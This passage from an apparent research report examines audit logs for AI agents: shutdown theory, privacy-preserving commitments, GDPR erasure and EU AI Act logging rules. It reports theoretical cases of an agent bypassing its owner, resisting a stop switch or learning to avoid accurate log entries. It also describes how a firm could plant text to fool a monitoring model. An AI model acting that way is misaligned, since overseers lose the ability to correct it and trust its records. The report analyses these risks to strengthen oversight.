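Asking is better than sending only if *q* is above 0.7. If the agent is certain that the email is worth 10, asking is worth 10*q*, so any chance that the owner will make a mistake gives the agent a reason to bypass them. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a model in which the person first signals a preference. When that person is not fully rational, the agent will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not.

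The off-switch game has no log, but it suggests a reason for an agent to keep an accurate one. An owner with accurate records should make better decisions, which raises *q* and gives the agent more reason to defer. This reason disappears if the agent is confident that it knows better than the owner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people shouldn't hold the switch, and give the example of a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car.

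Stops can also affect what an agent learns. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If the robot learns from these interruptions, going outside seems worth only about 0.5, so it stays indoors. An email agent that learned from its stops might similarly avoid whatever triggers them, including accurate log entries.

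Whether this happens depends on the learning method. Sarsa, a common method, updates its estimates using the action the agent takes next, even if an interruption forced it. Q-learning uses the best available action instead, so the forced action doesn't bias it in the same way. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning eventually learns to act as if no more interruptions will come, and that a modified Sarsa can do so too. The proof requires the agent to be able to explore its whole environment repeatedly. It also allows an interruption to fail sometimes after someone presses the button, with the chance of failure shrinking towards zero. That may be acceptable in a simulation, but a deployed agent should stop the first time someone presses the button.

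These results concern simplified agents with explicit rewards, and today's language-model agents may behave differently. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", and would rather build one that doesn't want to resist. Nobody can yet verify that a deployed agent has no such desire, so its owner needs a stop that works even if the agent resists.

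### May an owner run an agent unmonitored?

An owner can have good reasons to turn logging off. Logs of an agent's work may contain medical details, legal advice or employees' private messages, and every stored copy can leak. NIST recommends limiting personal information in audit records when nobody needs it for operations. Shi and DiFranzo cite research in which record-keeping meant for accountability raised concerns about surveillance and met resistance at work. People also write and send emails without an outside administrator, so it may seem odd to require one when they use software for the same job.

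The case against letting an owner turn off logging is strongest when other people bear the risk. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. That passenger never agreed to let the agent run unmonitored and has no way to find out what it did, while the owner saves the cost of logging and may escape blame. The comparison with ordinary email is also imperfect, because an investigator can question the person who sent an email, but there may be nobody who knows what happened during an unlogged agent run.

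A workable division would let the owner keep its internal activity private but require an independent record of actions that affect others. For the email agent, the gateway could record each external email's recipient, time and attachment hash, and leave the agent's drafts and notes unlogged. The boundary isn't perfect, since an unlogged change the agent makes to a file on Monday may reach a client on Tuesday. But the gateway can apply it automatically, so the owner doesn't have to decide whether each email matters to others.

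Shi and DiFranzo point out that an operator can hold a full technical trace of an action while the person affected has no notice of it, no reference number for it and no way to have it corrected. An owner whose agent acts on outsiders should therefore give them a reference number they can use to ask about the action, without giving them the whole log.

Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the entries needed to decide a claim, and whether missing entries should ever count as a violation. The answer can depend on why they are missing. If a storage failure destroyed the entries despite reasonable care, the claim should remain undecidable. If the owner signed an order to turn off logging, or ignored a failure beyond an agreed repair time, the contract could set a presumption against the owner on any point the missing entries would have settled. The owner could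 still rebut the presumption with other evidence, such as the gateway's log.

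## How much can be proved without exposing private data?

The records needed to check a claim about an agent usually contain other people's information. The email agent's trace includes the employee's instructions, the text of every document the agent opened, and the names of people in those documents who may not know the agent exists. It also includes the firm's secrets, such as its prices. An auditor needs some of this information to check the March claim, but rarely all of it.

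A fuller record is more useful to an investigator but exposes more private data. To find out why the agent emailed a press address, an investigator would want the instructions, the documents and the model's reasoning, which the employee, the client and the firm would most like to keep private. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a summary protects this material but may omit the evidence someone needs to challenge a decision. They recommend giving each kind of reader a separate view. An outsider affected by an action may need only the action, the authority claimed for it, the responsible organisation and a way to get it corrected.

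### Who appears in the records

For *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems at work. In 41% of responses, people reported that their organisation recorded information about users, and in 29%, that it recorded information about employees of other organisations. Some respondents worried that a leak of these records would help competitors.

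In the survey, 47% said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and 23 respondents said employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described people changing large amounts of data to meet their performance targets and changing it back after the audit. Logs may therefore become less accurate if employees see them as surveillance. The survey recruited respondents online and covered algorithmic systems of all kinds, so the percentages aren't rates for firms that use AI agents.

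The simplest protection is to record less, but nobody can later audit what the firm didn't record. With cryptography, the firm can instead keep a full record and show each reader a small, checkable part of it.

### Why a plain hash can give the data away

Publishing the hash of a private value can reveal the value if there are few enough possibilities to try them all, even when the hash function works as designed. Nobody can feasibly run the function backwards, but anyone can hash guesses and check whether one matches the published hash. A ten-digit phone number, for example, has ten billion possible values, and a machine that computes a billion hashes a second can try them all in ten seconds.

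A plain hash can expose a document's contents too. Suppose a rival knows the firm's standard contract and lacks only the price, a whole number of dollars below one million. The rival can hash a million versions within seconds and find the one the agent sent. Even if nobody could guess the document, anyone who already has a copy can confirm that the firm sent that exact file. The permission and gateway logs for tx-19 both contain a plain hash of the attachment, which is reasonable while the logs stay inside the firm but risky if the firm publishes them.

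Merkle proofs can leak in the same way. The inclusion proof for entry 3 contains L₄, the hash of entry 4. If entry 4 records only a time and a recipient, the lawyer who receives the proof can hash guesses at the entry and compare them with L₄. With 3,600 seconds in an hour and 500 likely recipients, there are 1.8 million combinations, which the same machine could try in about two milliseconds.

### Opening one field of one entry

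A commitment is a value that fixes data without revealing it. To make one, the logging software picks a random number, called a salt, and computes:

C = H(salt, value)

If the salt has 128 random bits, testing one guess at the value means trying about 3.4 × 10³⁸ salts, which would take about 10²² years at a billion hashes a second. The operator can later reveal the salt and value, and anyone can recompute C from them. The operator can't substitute a different value without finding another combination of salt and value that has the same hash.

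The salt must stay secret until then. Websites often store salts next to hashed passwords, which only stops attackers from using one prepared list against every account. If the phone number's salt were public, the attack would still take ten seconds.

If the firm gives each field its own salt, it can open some fields of an entry and keep the others closed, which is called selective disclosure. The table shows how this could work for tx-19, with invented commitments shortened to four characters.

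| Field | Value | Commitment | What the client receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:02:14 | 3fa1 | Value and salt |
| Recipient | The outside lawyer's address | 90be | Value and salt |
| Attachment | Hash of the file | e7d0 | Value and salt |
| Permission | The server's reference number | 52c9 | Value and salt |
| Instruction | The employee's request | c418 | Commitment only |
| Notes | The agent's reasoning | 07da | Commitment only |

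1. The logging software computes a commitment for each field. It includes the field's name in the hash, so that nobody can later pass off one field as another.
2. It hashes the six commitments together in a fixed order. The result is the entry's hash in the Merkle tree, and witnesses sign the checkpoint as usual.
3. When the client asks about tx-19, the firm sends four values with their salts, the other two commitments and an inclusion proof.
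4. The client recomputes the four commitments, combines them with the other two, and checks that the result leads to the signed root.

The client now knows that the four values have been in the log since the checkpoint. It learns nothing about the instruction and the notes except that they exist. The salts also prevent anyone from guessing the contents of neighbouring entries from their hashes in the proof.

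A commitment fixes whatever the software wrote, true or not. The firm also chooses which fields to open, so its contract with the client should list the fields it must open for each type of question. The software has to split each entry into fields when it writes the entry. If the whole email address is one field, the firm can't later reveal only the part after the @ sign.

Fresh salts also make records harder to match, because the gateway's and the server's commitments to the same attachment differ. The departments that keep the logs could instead use a keyed hash, which requires a secret key and gives the same output for the same input. The auditor can then match entries, and outsiders without the key can't test guesses. But outsiders who see the log can still tell when a value recurs. They could learn, for example, that the agent sent 40 emails to one unknown recipient.

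Proving a claim about a whole month exposes much more data than proving one about a single email. To show that no email in March went to a competitor, the firm would have to reveal the recipient in every entry. A zero-knowledge proof could instead show that every recipient is on an approved list without revealing who they are. This should take far less computation than proving that a model produced a given reply, because it only requires comparing addresses with a list.

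### What encryption leaves visible

In Sello, the services that an agent calls publish receipts that only the agent's owner can decrypt. Figuera acknowledges that each receipt's readable header still reveals which service signed it and includes a token reference, a hash of the permission the agent presented. The log adds the time. All receipts are the same size, so their length reveals nothing about their contents, but anyone can group them by token reference and count them.

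| Day | Service that signed | Receipts with the same token reference |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | A law firm's portal | 3 |
| Tuesday | A company that hosts documents for takeover talks | 41 |
| Friday | A regulator's merger-filing service | 1 |

Nobody can read the documents, but the pattern suggests a takeover. An observer would still need to know whose token it is. Each service the agent called has seen the token and probably knows who its customer is, so the law firm could compute the hash and look up the agent's dealings with the other two. Figuera requires tokens to contain at least 128 bits of unpredictable data, which stops strangers from guessing a token, but services that already hold it can still compute the hash.

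The firm could give the agent a separate token for each service so that the receipts no longer share a reference, but it would then have to track more tokens to find its own receipts. Figuera suggests private information retrieval, a technique for fetching an entry from a database without revealing which one. This would hide the owner's searches from the log's operator, but anyone who downloaded the whole log could still group the receipts.

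### Four ways to let outsiders check

An owner can reveal less by keeping the log on their own computer and publishing only its checkpoints. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) argues that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what AI agents do on their own hardware. Zhang's software, PunkGo, runs on the owner's computer. It checks each action an agent submits against the agent's permissions and adds the action to a Merkle tree. Processing an action took a median of 1.3 milliseconds or less. The owner can export the entries for any period with proofs that others can verify for themselves.

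PunkGo can produce signed checkpoints but doesn't yet send them to anyone, so a person with full control of the computer can still rewrite the log. Zhang says PunkGo doesn't defend against this attack.

PunkGo's log also covers less than "complete" suggests. When an agent runs a program, PunkGo records the agent's own account of the result. It checks that the submitted hashes have the right format, but not that they match any real file. It leaves refused actions out of the log. In Zhang's test, all 15 permitted actions had entries and the 5 forbidden attempts had none, so an auditor wouldn't learn that the agent had tried to exceed its permissions.

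The table compares this design with three alternatives.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can verify | What they learn | Whom they must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local log with only its checkpoints published (Zhang) | That an entry shown to them was in the log by a certain checkpoint | How many entries the log has and how fast it grows | The computer's owner, and the agent's account of its actions |
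| Receipts encrypted to the owner (Figuera) | That a service signed a receipt and the log hasn't changed it | Which services the agent used, when and how often | The services, the token issuer, and the owner to show what the receipts contain |
| Disclosure to an auditor on demand | The auditor can check opened fields against a checkpoint; others can check only who signed the opinion | The auditor sees what the operator opens; others see the opinion | The auditor, and whoever supplies the records |
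| Auditing program in protected hardware | Which program ran and what it answered | The agreed answer | The chip maker, the program, and whoever supplies the records |

None of these arrangements proves that the records are complete. In a dispute over a few emails, disclosure to an auditor is probably the most practical option, because it needs no special hardware and the auditor can ask follow-up questions. However, a person outside the firm reads private material and may keep a copy, which can leak. Selective disclosure reduces that risk if the parties know in advance which fields matter.

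### An auditing program in protected hardware

Some questions require reading whole documents. Suppose the client wants to know whether its confidential designs were in any attachment the agent sent in March. The firm can't let the client's auditor read attachments that belong to other clients. A program could read them instead, in the following steps.

1. The firm and the client write a plan that lists the records to go in, the code and questions to run, and the exact form of the answer. Both sign it.
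2. The program, which includes an openly available language model, starts in a protected part of a processor. Both sides use attestation to check that it is the program they agreed on.
3. The program creates a pair of keys inside the protected hardware. The firm encrypts the attachments with the public key, and the client does the same with a description of its designs.
4. The program decrypts the data, rejects any request outside the plan and runs the agreed steps.
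5. A short piece of fixed code releases the agreed answer, such as "yes" or "no", and nothing else.

The fixed code matters because a language model may malfunction. If only one yes-or-no answer can leave the hardware, a faulty model can give the wrong answer but can't release a document.

However, a series of small answers can still reveal private data. Thirty-four well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify any ten-digit phone number, because their answers can distinguish about 17 billion (2³⁴) possibilities. The plan must therefore limit how many questions each side may ask. Totals can also reveal private data, even if the program refuses to report on groups of fewer than three people. Someone could find out whether a particular employee emailed a journalist by asking how many of the 12 people in a department did, then asking the same about the other 11.

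The same design could ease a conflict between AI companies and their customers. Some companies offer selected business customers zero data retention, which means they don't store the customer's requests or the model's replies after processing them. These companies can then check only one request at a time, so they may miss a harmful project split into harmless-looking requests.

Under a relaxed version, the company stores the traffic but encrypts it with a key that only the protected program can use. The program answers only safety questions that the customer has agreed to, so the company can look for patterns across months of requests without its staff reading them. This is no longer zero retention, and a flaw in the hardware could expose data that otherwise wouldn't exist. Under either version, the contract should state any exceptions, such as requests that a safety filter flags or that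 a court orders the company to keep.

The language model is the weakest part of the design. It may wrongly flag a document, so the firm needs a way to appeal, such as proposing a second question whose answer would clear the document. But a dishonest firm could use repeated appeals to learn how to get past the model, so the program should log every failed attempt. The firm can also test text on its own copy of the model until it finds some that makes the model answer "no", then plant that text in a document. This is harder if the program picks at random from several models when it starts, because the text would have to work on all of them.

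The program also can't read an attachment that the firm withholds. A person still has to check from time to time that the agent can't send email without leaving a record.

An open-source prototype runs the whole procedure on real protected hardware, but it isn't ready for private data because anyone can sign in to its public demonstration as either party and see both sides' records, and no hostile party has tested it yet. A safer early use would be checking the March claim, which needs no language model. The program could release only the verdict and the number of undecided emails.

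### Erasing data from a log that cannot change

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, to have organisations erase their personal data. Suppose the outside lawyer asks the firm to erase the address recorded for tx-19. If the firm removes it from an ordinary hash-chained log, the hashes no longer match, and witnesses will refuse to sign because they can't tell a lawful erasure from tampering.

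Zhang offers two legal reasons why the conflict may be narrower than it seems. Someone who runs an agent on a home computer is usually processing their own data, and the GDPR exempts household activity. Laws that require logging may also override a request for erasure. The first reason doesn't help the firm. It is also weaker than it sounds for home users, because an agent that reads a person's inbox also records data about the people who wrote to them, and a freelancer's correspondence with clients is unlikely to count as household activity.

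Three technical methods allow deletion without breaking the log.

| Method | What the firm deletes | What remains in the log | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping data outside the log | The value and its salt | A commitment | Other copies of the value and salt may survive |
| Encrypting each entry | The key | Text that nobody can read | A copied key, or a future break in the encryption, would reveal it |
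| Using a hash with a secret shortcut | The text of the entry | Replacement text with the same hash | Whoever knows the shortcut can rewrite any entry |

The first method uses the same commitments as selective disclosure. The firm deletes the lawyer's address and its salt but keeps the commitment 90be, so the entry's hash and the Merkle tree stay valid. Engineers call such a structure redactable because part of it can be removed without invalidating the rest. The method fails if the log contains a plain hash of the address, because anyone could still test guesses against it after the firm deletes the address.

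Zhang proposes the second method for organisations but hasn't built it. The log's hashes cover the encrypted text, so destroying the key doesn't affect them. Each person who may ask for erasure needs a separate key for their data. If one key covers the whole entry for tx-19, erasing the lawyer's address also erases the employee's instruction. Sello has this problem on a larger scale, because all its receipts are encrypted to the owner's key. Destroying that key to satisfy one person's request would also make the receipts about everyone else unreadable. Figuera warns that an owner who loses the key can never read past receipts again.

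The third method removes the most data, but the log no longer proves that its entries are unaltered. Whoever holds the secret can replace an entry without changing its hash, so an operator who held it could alter past entries while every witness kept signing the log. Splitting the secret among several organisations, so that all of them must approve a change, would reduce this risk.

Deletion can also destroy evidence. Chappidi and colleagues mention a British police force's face recognition system that deleted images of people it didn't recognise, to protect their privacy. The deletions later made it harder to assess whether the system was fair. An auditor who examines the March claim after the firm has erased a recipient may have to mark that email undecidable. The firm can limit the loss by having an auditor test the entry and sign the result before the erasure. It should also log the date,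 field and reason for the erasure, so that an auditor can distinguish it from suppression.

### Is a leftover hash still personal data?

Whichever method the firm uses, something remains in the log. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, has dealt with the same problem on blockchains. Its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) became final on 7 July. They replaced an April 2025 version after a public consultation, according to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026).

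El Derecho's *El Comité Europeo de Protección de Datos aprueba las Directrices* reports that the EDPB advises against putting readable personal data on a blockchain. Organisations should keep the data in ordinary systems and record only keyed hashes or commitments on the chain. To honour a request for erasure, they can destroy the keys or delete the data held off the chain, so that what remains is effectively anonymous to third parties. They must also assess the effect on people's privacy before they start. The recommended storage method is close to the first two methods in the table. An operator's own log isn't necessarily a blockchain, but the advice also applies to a public log such as Sello's, since the owner can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

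Whether the remaining hash counts as personal data is less settled. If it does, the GDPR still applies to it, and deleting the salt may not be enough. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) address the general question, but they are a draft open for comment until 30 October 2026. According to Mondaq's *The EDPB’s Anonymisation Standard* (2026), the risk that someone could identify a person need not be zero but must be "insignificant". An organisation has to consider the cost and time needed to identify someone, the available technology and any extra information that could reasonably be obtained.

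The answer can also depend on who holds the data. *EDPS v SRB*, decided by the EU's Court of Justice in September 2025, concerned data that an organisation had stripped of names and passed to someone else. According to Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026), the EDPB concludes from the case that the same data can be personal for an organisation that holds the key and anonymous for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. But a company that processes data on a customer's instructions must treat them as personal if that customer can identify the people. The draft would probably give these results for the lawyer's address in tx-19.

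| Who holds the leftover value | What would identify the lawyer | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
| The firm, before it deletes the address and salt | The address and salt | Personal data |
| An archiving company that follows the firm's instructions | The firm's copy of the address and salt | Personal data |
| A client that keeps the log for its own purposes | Nothing it can realistically obtain | Anonymous |
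| Anyone, after the firm deletes the address and salt | Nothing, if no other copy survives | Anonymous |
| Anyone, if the log used a plain hash | A list of likely addresses | Personal data |

The second and third rows show why the draft is contentious. The archiving company and the client hold identical data and neither can open it, yet the GDPR would apply only to the archiving company. The commentator in *Privacy Corner* finds the EDPB's reasoning on this point hard to follow. But the rule does stop a firm from avoiding the GDPR by hiring another company to store its data.

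A stricter reading is possible even for a salted commitment. Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain* (2026) describes the draft's three tests: nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to another record about the same person, or infer anything specific and meaningful from it. Data that pass all three may count as anonymous, and data that fail one need further assessment. A commitment appears in only one entry, so a cautious regulator might decide that it isolates a record, although nobody can tell whose.

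The entry's other fields are a more practical concern. After the firm deletes the lawyer's address, the entry may still show that the agent sent an email at 10:02:14 with a particular attachment. The recipient's mail server logged an arrival at almost the same moment, so anyone with both logs could work out whose address the firm had erased. The firm could also delete the exact time and the attachment's hash, but an auditor would then have little left to match with the gateway's log.

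## What do laws and technical standards require?

The EU AI Act has the most direct legal rules on AI systems' records. It requires systems it classifies as high-risk to log automatically, and the logs to be kept for at least six months. Its logging rules don't require anyone outside the company to hold or check the logs. Technical standards and internet drafts add more detail, but none is law and the main ones are unfinished.

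### Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives the basic duty. A high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime, and its logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

1. identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
2. helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market
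3. helping the deployer monitor the system in use

The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. If a firm rents an email agent, the firm is the deployer and the vendor is the provider. A firm that builds an agent for its own use is both.

Article 12 specifies what logs must contain for only one type of system, remote biometric identification, such as cameras that recognise faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the provider has to work out which events to log to serve the three purposes. If an agent emails job applicants' files, the article doesn't expressly require its log to name the recipient or the person who approved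 the email.

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) to keep the logs that they control. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise.

Six months can be too short for an audit. If these rules had applied to tx-19, the email of 4 March 2026, and the six-month minimum had been an appropriate retention period, the firm could have deleted the log entry in early September. A client who discovered a leak in October would have had to rely on records from the mail gateway or the recipient's server.

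Fines under the EU AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, caps the fine at the lower of the two amounts for companies just above the size limit for small and medium-sized firms.

### Which agents, and from when

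The EU AI Act classifies systems by what they do, so being an agent doesn't make a system high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as scoring credit applications, filtering CVs, deciding who gets healthcare benefits and sorting emergency calls. Annex I lists EU safety laws for products such as medical devices and lifts, and an AI system that is part of such a product can also be high-risk.

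Summarising a folder and emailing documents are not in themselves Annex III uses, so Help Net Security's article is too broad in describing developers' agents as "probably high-risk". If a firm also used the agent to rank job applicants, the logging duty would probably apply. A system that doesn't materially influence decisions may be exempt, but that is hard to argue for an agent that acts on its own results.

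High-risk systems with Annex III uses must meet the EU AI Act's requirements, including logging, from 2 December 2027. Those that are part of Annex I products have until 2 August 2028. The original general date, which still appears in older guides, was 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed the requirements because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It also moved machinery out of the part of Annex I where the Act's requirements apply directly. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements, including on logging, into the machinery rules.

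Systems already on the market have a further exemption. If a provider lawfully supplies a high-risk system before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only after a significant change in its design. Supplying one unit before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. Agents change often, so their exemption will largely depend on whether replacing the underlying model or adding an email tool counts as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed significantly.

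### What the articles leave out

Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act don't require independent storage, outside witnesses or any proof that the log is complete. A provider could keep the only copy of the log, unsigned and without a hash chain, on its own server and still satisfy their wording. The Act separately requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter how they work, but this doesn't stop an operator from editing its own log.

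A Help Net Security piece acknowledges that Article 12 never mentions tamper-proof logs, but argues that a log has no value as evidence if someone could alter it undetected. Its author is developing a tool that signs agents' actions. The argument goes too far, because an unsigned log can still be good evidence against the operator that wrote it.

Under Article 21 of the Act, a provider must give a competent authority the logs it controls if the authority makes a reasoned request. The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. The European Union's amendment lets the office demand information, inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover or income on companies that don't cooperate. But no regulator has to use these investigative powers on a regular schedule, so an agent could run for years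 without anyone outside the company reading its log.

### Two unfinished standards

Technical standards could supply some of the missing detail. Companies can choose whether to follow them, but if the EU cites a standard written for the Act in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a company that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Two standards on logging were still in preparation in September 2026.

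| | ISO/IEC 24970 | prEN 18229-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Type | International standard on AI system logging | European standard on logging under the AI Act |
| Stage | Final draft | Draft, after a consultation scheduled for 28 May to 27 July 2026 |
| Planned European publication | June 2027 | May 2027 |

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard provides the technical basis and the European standard links it to the Act. If the European standard is published on schedule, providers of Annex III systems will have about six months to apply it before their duties begin.

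A 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, available in part through CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), has sections on when to log, what to log, and who may read the logs. Ordinary operation, automated monitoring or human intervention can trigger an entry. One section covers monitoring the logging component for anomalies, which could include a gap in logging revealed by a missed heartbeat. The component may be part of the AI system or linked to it, so both a harness and a separate gateway could qualify. The draft also warns that developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running, which is a reasonable argument against one fixed list of fields.

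VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from a German engineering association, summarises the same draft. Logs must record details such as error codes, retries and recovery steps. Only logs needed for legal or regulatory purposes require long-term storage. An outside party may access logs if it has permission and can guarantee that it will store them securely and later delete them. The provisions VDE lists let each organisation set its own rules on who may write or delete logs, so they don't support its conclusion that these measures guarantee trustworthy records.

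The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is closer to the Act. It defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that doesn't happen, so a missing approval could count as something to log. It also ties log retention to the type of harm. If a foreseeable harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone could identify the harm and trace its cause. Nobody can undo the disclosure of a medical file, so the provider of an agent that handles such files might have to keep logs for much longer than six months.

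CEN's draft defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", which covers missing log entries as well as altered ones, but the definition doesn't provide a way to find the missing ones. The draft explains traceability as the ability to reconstruct how a system worked from the logs that the system itself generated. An authority that relied on those logs alone couldn't rule out that the system had sent an email without recording it.

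### Two Internet-Drafts on agent records

The IETF publishes proposals called Internet-Drafts. Anyone can submit one, and each expires after six months unless its authors update it. Words such as "MUST" in a draft apply only to software that claims to follow it. As Zhao points out, a draft creates no legal duty. A client could still bind a vendor to a draft by writing it into their contract.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format for agents, with hash-chained entries and optional signatures. The other draft, AIMS, which an IETF working group backs, covers agents' identity and permissions. Under AIMS, a confirmation in a chat window is not authorisation by itself.

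The two drafts differ in how fully they specify who writes an entry. Sharif grades agents by how well others can verify their identity. At the two lowest levels, an agent may write its own records, and its first entry should declare this. From the third level up, a separate component such as a gateway should write the records and sign them with its own key. Sharif argues that such a component has no incentive to omit anything, but this argument doesn't cover an operator that runs the gateway itself. The AIMS provisions that Zhao cites don't specify who must write the record. A third draft, by Kuehlewind and Birkholz, has every organisation involved keep its own record.

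Sharif's draft is also the stricter of the two about timing. If the software refuses an action or refers it to a person, it must write the entry before the action could have run. In systems classed as high-risk under Annex III, the same rule covers every message sent, payment made or database changed, and a second entry then records the result. For tx-19, the first entry would have shown that the software had authorised the email before sending it. However, whatever writes the entries also labels them as made before or after the action, so if someone broke the draft's rules by adding the first entry afterwards, nobody could tell from the log alone. AIMS, as Zhao quotes it, is meant to let people reconstruct an agent's behaviour after it has acted.

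Neither draft appears to require an outside party. The Sharif draft recommends getting a signed timestamp from an independent authority at the two highest levels, and storing a hash of each finished session in a separate system. A timestamp would expose an entry written too late, but not a missing one. AIMS requires tamper-evident audit records, which a hash chain or signature can provide without an outside party.

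Both formats would also omit information an auditor would need to check the March claim. Zhao notes that the seven fields AIMS requires include the action requested but not details such as the recipient. Sharif's format stores the details only as a single hash, so an auditor would need the exact original values to check it. Sharif says such a hash can't be reversed, but as with any plain hash, someone could guess the values and test whether their hash matches.

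Erasing an entry creates another weakness in Sharif's format. The software replaces the entry with a marker that holds the old entry's hash, and checking programs must accept the resulting break in the chain. Readers can see that something was deleted, but the chain no longer protects the marker's text, so an operator could change the stated reason or the type of action.

Sharif presents the format as a way to comply with the AI Act, but misdescribes parts of the Act. Sharif wrongly says that Article 12 requires logs to conform to recognised standards, and attributes the six-month minimum for keeping logs to Article 12 instead of Articles 19 and 26. Sharif also gives August 2026 as the starting date, although the draft appeared after the amendment changed that date. Conforming to the draft therefore doesn't prove that a company complies with the Act.

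### Illinois and California

State measures in the United States mainly concern audits. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits, starting in 2028, of large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. A firm that only runs an email agent isn't such a developer, so the bill wouldn't require an audit of its logs. An auditor might ask a developer for samples of agents' actions to test its safeguards, as outside investigators did at OpenAI. But an audit of a developer's safety procedures doesn't require the developer's customers to record what their agents do.

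The 2025 version of California's SB 813 proposed that the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, who would then have a defence in some lawsuits over injuries. The 2025 version of AB 1405, another California bill, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. These proposals could make auditors more trustworthy, but they didn't specify which actions a deployed agent must record, so an approved auditor might still have no usable log to examine.

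### Duties compared

In this table, "none found" means that no measure in the column imposes the duty on records of a deployed agent's actions.

| Duty | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Draft standards and Internet-Drafts (not law) | Illinois and California measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record actions | Automatic logging of relevant events (Article 12), from December 2027 or August 2028 | All four cover logging; Sharif's also requires some entries before the action | None found |
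| Retain records | At least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Sharif recommends 12 months for high-risk systems; prEN 18229-1 asks for longer if harm is irreversible | None found |
| Protect from alteration | None found that binds the operator | Sharif requires a hash chain; AIMS requires tamper-evident records | None found |
| Store independently | None found | Sharif recommends it for session hashes only | None found |
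| Submit to audit | Providers must give authorities logs on request; no regular outside audit found | None found | Illinois: annual audits of large frontier developers, but none found for the logs of firms that use agents |
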